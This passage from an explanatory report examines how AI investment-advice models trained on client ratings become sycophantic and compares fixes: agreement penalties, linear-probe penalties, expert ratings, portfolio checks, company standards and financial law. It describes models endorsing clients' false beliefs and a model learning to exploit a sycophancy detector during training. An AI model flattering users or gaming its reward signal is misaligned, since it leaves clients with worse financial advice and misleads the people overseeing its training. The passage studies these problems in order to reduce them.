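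Much of the worry about paternalism goes away if the adviser explains and the client decides. Beshears and colleagues prefer a doctor who works this way to a paternalist government. An advice model should correct a client's factual mistakes even if the client dislikes it. When the client's reason for a choice is a feeling or a value, the model should state the cost and accept the client's decision.

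How hard the model pushes also matters. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot talked many people into the worse of two funds, so being free to refuse gives a client only limited protection against a persuasive model that is wrong about their interests. If a client understands that the purchase price is irrelevant, knows about the $600 and still wants to keep the shares, the model should stop arguing and help them limit the risk, for example by putting new savings into a diversified fund.

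## Correcting the reward with penalties, experts and written standards

An advice model that corrects a client's mistakes may get lower ratings than one that agrees. A company that still wants to learn from ratings therefore has to limit their influence on the model. It can penalise agreement with false claims, use experts and fixed rules, or train the model to follow a written standard.

### A penalty on agreement

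Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false claim:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ(x) × A(x, y)

A is 1 if answer y agrees with the client and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty λ applies only when the client's claim is false. The researchers choose the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common than it was in the starting model:

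λ(x) = max(0, log(m₁ ÷ m₀) ÷ β)

m₁ and m₀ are the average weights exp(βr) of agreeing and correcting answers, and β is the optimisation pressure. If correcting answers already have the higher average weight, the penalty is 0 and training is unchanged.

In the losing-share example, the penalty equals the reward advantage of agreeing answers, log(0.65 ÷ 0.35) or 0.62, whatever the value of β. With this penalty, the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as it did before training, instead of 73% at β = 3. All agreeing answers lose the same amount, so clients' ratings still determine which kinds of agreement and correction the model prefers. Clients could teach it to explain taxes more clearly, for example. But the penalty doesn't lower the 30% rate, which the model learned before anyone rated its answers.

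In practice, agreeing answers earn different rewards, so the right penalty depends on how hard the developers train the model. Suppose half of the agreeing answers have a reward of 1.24 and half have a reward of 0, which leaves the average at 0.62. The formula then gives a penalty of 0.80 at β = 1 and 1.10 at β = 5. If the company set the penalty at 0.80 and later trained at β = 5, agreement would rise from 30% to 66%.

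Calculating a separate penalty for every message would take too much computing power and might not work for new messages. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single penalty that keeps agreement steady on average. Suppose clients prefer agreement 65% of the time on losing shares and 52.5% of the time on another topic, and the two topics come up equally often. At β = 3, a penalty of about 0.40 would keep average agreement at 30%. But the model would agree 45% of the time about losing shares and 15% of the time about the other topic, so clients with losing shares would get worse advice than before training.

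A larger penalty would fix this, and disagreeing more often with false claims does little harm. But the company risks also penalising agreement with clients who are right. Suppose a client sensibly wants to pay off a credit card before investing, the starting model agrees 90% of the time, and ratings favour neither answer. If the company mistakenly applied a penalty of 0.62 at β = 3, agreement would fall to 58%.

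### Telling false claims from wishes

To use the penalty, developers need to know which of a client's statements are false, and in investing this is often unclear. A client who thinks a fallen share is bound to recover is mistaken, but one who refuses to own tobacco companies is expressing a preference. A client who expects Microsoft to beat the market may turn out to be right, even if they are overconfident.

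A client's plan to keep shares that have fallen in price may rest on a false forecast, a dislike of selling at a loss, or both. Developers could penalise the model for endorsing the forecast but not for helping with the plan. The model could then help the client keep the shares without suggesting that the price will recover. The penalty would not cover false beliefs that the client never mentions.

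Developers also need software that detects agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest using another language model, a small purpose-built classifier, or a probe that reads a model's internal activity. They warn that people often only imply their views, and that a neutral answer is hard to tell from a mild endorsement. The model may learn to exploit the detector's errors during training. For instance, it might stop telling clients they are right to hold a share and instead give them four reasons to hold it and one to sell.

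The penalty also does not correct for tastes that clients share. If a client asks for a fund without expressing an opinion, the model can recommend last year's top-performing fund and avoid the penalty, because it has not agreed with any opinion.

### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues have not tried their penalty in training. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) ran the nearest test in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activity, to score each answer for sycophancy, and then subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward. They chose the multiple so that the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much between answers as the reward did.

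A language model then commented on 300 poems. For each poem, the user either said they really liked it, said they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the comments became more positive when the user gave an opinion. Papadatos and Freedman measured how much more often this happened when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. The difference would be zero for a model that ignored users' opinions and 100 percentage points for a completely sycophantic one.

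The researchers generated up to 32 comments at a time and selected the one with the highest reward. As they chose from more comments, the gap grew with the original reward but shrank with the penalty.

This is encouraging, but praising poems is very different from giving investment advice. The experiment selected among answers without training the language model, and it did not test whether the less sycophantic comments were better criticism. Papadatos and Freedman also acknowledge that probes can be unreliable in new situations. They describe an earlier attempt to reduce sycophancy by training models on example answers to survey questions about language research. Sycophancy on such questions fell by 20% on average, but the improvement did not carry over to questions about philosophy or politics. A penalty that reduces sycophancy about poems may similarly fail to reduce it in investment advice.

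Fein and colleagues also reduced reward models' biases about an answer's length and its position in a list by deleting single directions from the models' internal activity, as they did with confident wording. With all the changes applied together, average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, so the models lost little of their ability to recognise good answers.

Their results on length also show that a correction can go too far. An older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, sometimes favoured a short wrong answer over a long correct one. A company that penalised agreement too heavily could similarly produce a contrarian adviser.

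Fein and colleagues had less success with agreement. The reward models sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Deleting a direction for agreement could not lower these figures without also making the models less likely to side with users who were right, or causing other problems.

The two teams used different methods, but the difference in subject may also explain why one succeeded and the other struggled. A reward model loses little by ignoring a user's liking for a poem, which is weak evidence of its quality, whereas a user's answer to a factual question is often right, so agreement is useful. Clients often have sensible ideas about their finances too, so a company that penalised agreement would need to check that its model still supported good plans.

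Companies can also try to correct the client information a model reads before it answers. In the finance tests by Zhao and colleagues, attaching reliability scores to users' stored preferences moderately improved some models' accuracy. Training a model on examples with misleading preferences did not make it robust to new ones.

### Expert ratings

Experts can catch mistakes that clients do not notice, and nobody has to label the client's claims as true or false first. Experts might give low ratings to advice to chase returns or trade every week, even when the client has expressed no opinion. The company could then train the model on a weighted average of the rewards learned from clients and from experts.

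The more often experts prefer the correction, the more weight clients' ratings can safely have. If experts preferred the correction in the losing-share example 80% of the time, giving it a reward advantage of 1.39, clients' ratings could have up to 69% of the weight before training made agreement more common. If experts preferred it only 55% of the time, the limit would be 24%.

The less favourable case is quite possible, since the Canadian advisers discussed earlier shared many of their clients' mistakes. Experts like these might correct a misunderstanding about tax but approve an overpriced fund. Advisers who hold riskier portfolios tend to recommend more risk, so a company's choice of experts could change how much risk its model recommends.

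Companies could screen experts with questions that have clear answers, such as a choice between two funds that track the same index but charge different fees. They should also give experts a list of alternatives and a description of the client's finances, because an expert who sees only the recommendation for JPMorgan's 9% note has no more reason to object than the client does.

Experts' judgement also needs enough influence. In Meta's experiment, helpfulness fell even though it had more than twice the weight of predicted hearts, and OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

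### Checks on products and portfolios

Software can identify some bad advice without relying on anyone's opinion. It can compare what products at the same price would pay in each possible outcome and reject the dominated ones, such as JPMorgan's 9% note. The check requires a complete list of what the client can buy, because the 9% note would pass if the 11.25% note were missing from the list.

Most bad investments are not dominated so clearly, so the company would also need limits on fees. For example, it could reject any index fund if its annual cost is more than 0.1 percentage points above that of the cheapest available fund for the same index. The software would have to add up all the charges for each client, since which fund is cheaper can depend on how much the client invests, as it did in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues.

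A fee limit alone could make some advice worse, because a single stock has no annual fund fee. The company would therefore also need to limit concentration, which it could measure with the same sum-of-squares score as Loos and colleagues. A client with half their money in their employer's shares and half in a broad fund would score about 25% if the software counted the companies inside the fund separately. If it treated funds as single holdings, a client with everything in a world share fund would score 100%.

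Concentration limits need some judgement too. A portfolio split equally among ten technology shares scores only 10% for concentration, though the shares may all fall together. A client who would owe a lot of tax on a sale might have a good reason to reduce a large holding gradually.

These limits would not detect the disposition effect or return chasing, but the company could check for both with the paired cases from the experiment proposed earlier.

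A company could apply some of these checks before it uses clients' ratings. The model would write several answers, software would discard any that broke the rules, and the reward model would choose among the rest. Clients' preferences would then mostly affect the tone and the explanation.

But choosing the highest-scoring answer would also favour bad advice that the software had missed. Suppose 20% of the model's answers recommend an overpriced fund, the reward model scores those answers highest, and the software misses one in ten of them. If the model writes one answer, the client has a 2% chance of getting bad advice that passed the check. If it writes 16, the chance rises to 28%. Without the check, it would be 97%.

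### What companies' standards require

No set of portfolio rules can cover everything a client might ask, so AI companies also write general standards for how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's standard for its general-access models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say they want Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. They also warn against technology that serves people's "short-term interest to their long-term detriment".

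Under the constitution, Claude should avoid sycophancy and not encourage reliance that is not in the user's interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. That probably covers an investor who wants to be told which diversified fund to buy, but not one who keeps coming back for trading ideas and regrets it. Claude can voice concerns about a request, but should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and avoid being paternalistic.

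OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly says that the assistant may politely push back when a request goes against the user's best interests, while respecting the user's final decision. The assistant must not pursue revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and a good answer explains that the free plan may be enough.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 revision of the standard that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This is directly relevant when a client insists that a fallen share must recover.

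These standards leave more room for conflicts of interest when another business provides the chatbot. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells the assistant to steer customers towards its own products and not to bring up other shops' products, and OpenAI considers it correct to comply. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to follow a business's restrictions when they plausibly have a legitimate purpose, but to give more harmful instructions less benefit of the doubt. A bank could probably give a legitimate reason for discussing only its own funds, and its clients might then never hear about cheaper ones.

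### What the law requires

Financial regulation addresses these conflicts more directly. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest, adopted in 2019, requires American brokers to act in retail customers' best interest when recommending investments, and not to put their own interest first. Brokers must consider costs and reasonably available alternatives, but they do not always have to recommend the cheapest product. Registered investment advisers have a separate fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to serve their clients' interests.

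A broker who offered both JPMorgan notes and recommended the 9% one would struggle to defend that recommendation under this rule, even if the customer was satisfied.

The UK's Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, provide fair value and monitor customers' outcomes. A bank that judged its advice model only by clients' ratings would probably fall short of the duty, because satisfied clients may still be paying too much.

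Both duties fall on the firm, so a broker or bank should not be able to escape them by having a model give the advice. It is less clear how far they protect someone who asks a general chatbot which fund to buy. The chatbot's developer may be neither a broker nor a regulated adviser, and whether an answer counts as regulated advice can depend on how personal and specific it is. Neither duty prohibits training on client ratings, but the resulting advice must still meet the standard.

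### Whether written standards change behaviour

A written standard can affect a model through the prompt or through training. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Such rankings could replace some of the comparisons clients would otherwise make. But the model has to interpret the standard, and a model that already rates Apple shares as a sensible choice for most people might rank advice to buy them highly.

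Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always follow these standards. Anthropic asks readers to remember the gap between intention and reality, and OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* dates the first version to 2024, so OpenAI already had a written standard in April 2025, but it still released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

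OpenAI now tests more systematically how well models follow its Model Spec, using a set of tests presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Such tests can show whether a model pushes back when it should, but they do not measure whether its users end up better off.

There is more direct evidence that instructions in a prompt can improve investment advice, but some instructions made little difference in the tests by Winder and colleagues and by Choukhmane and colleagues. A company therefore has to test each instruction, even if it sounds sensible.

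Legal duties do not guarantee good advice either. American brokers already had to recommend suitable investments when Mullainathan and colleagues found advisers encouraging clients to chase returns. Regulation Best Interest sets a higher standard, but regulators still have to detect violations. Violations may be easier to detect in an advice model, because a regulator could give it thousands of test cases without sending auditors to pose as customers.

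### The corrections compared

| Correction | Information needed | Biases addressed | Ways to fail | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on agreement | Which client claims are false, and whether an answer endorses them | Sycophancy, but not tastes that clients share | Penalises support for good plans; training exploits errors in the detector | Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy about poems; Fein and colleagues could not remove wrong agreement without side effects |
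| Experts and objective checks | Reliable experts, complete product lists, fees and the client's holdings | Experts: potentially all the main biases. Checks: high fees, dominated products and concentration | Experts share clients' mistakes; product lists are incomplete; rules ignore unusual circumstances | Researchers have used the measures to find investors' mistakes, but not to train an advice model on client ratings |
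| Written standards and legal duties | A clear standard, a way to train on it and tests of compliance | Any bias that the standard covers, including sycophancy | Vague wording, conflicting business instructions, weak enforcement or gaps in the law | Some prompts improved advice; the effect of company standards on clients' wealth is unknown |
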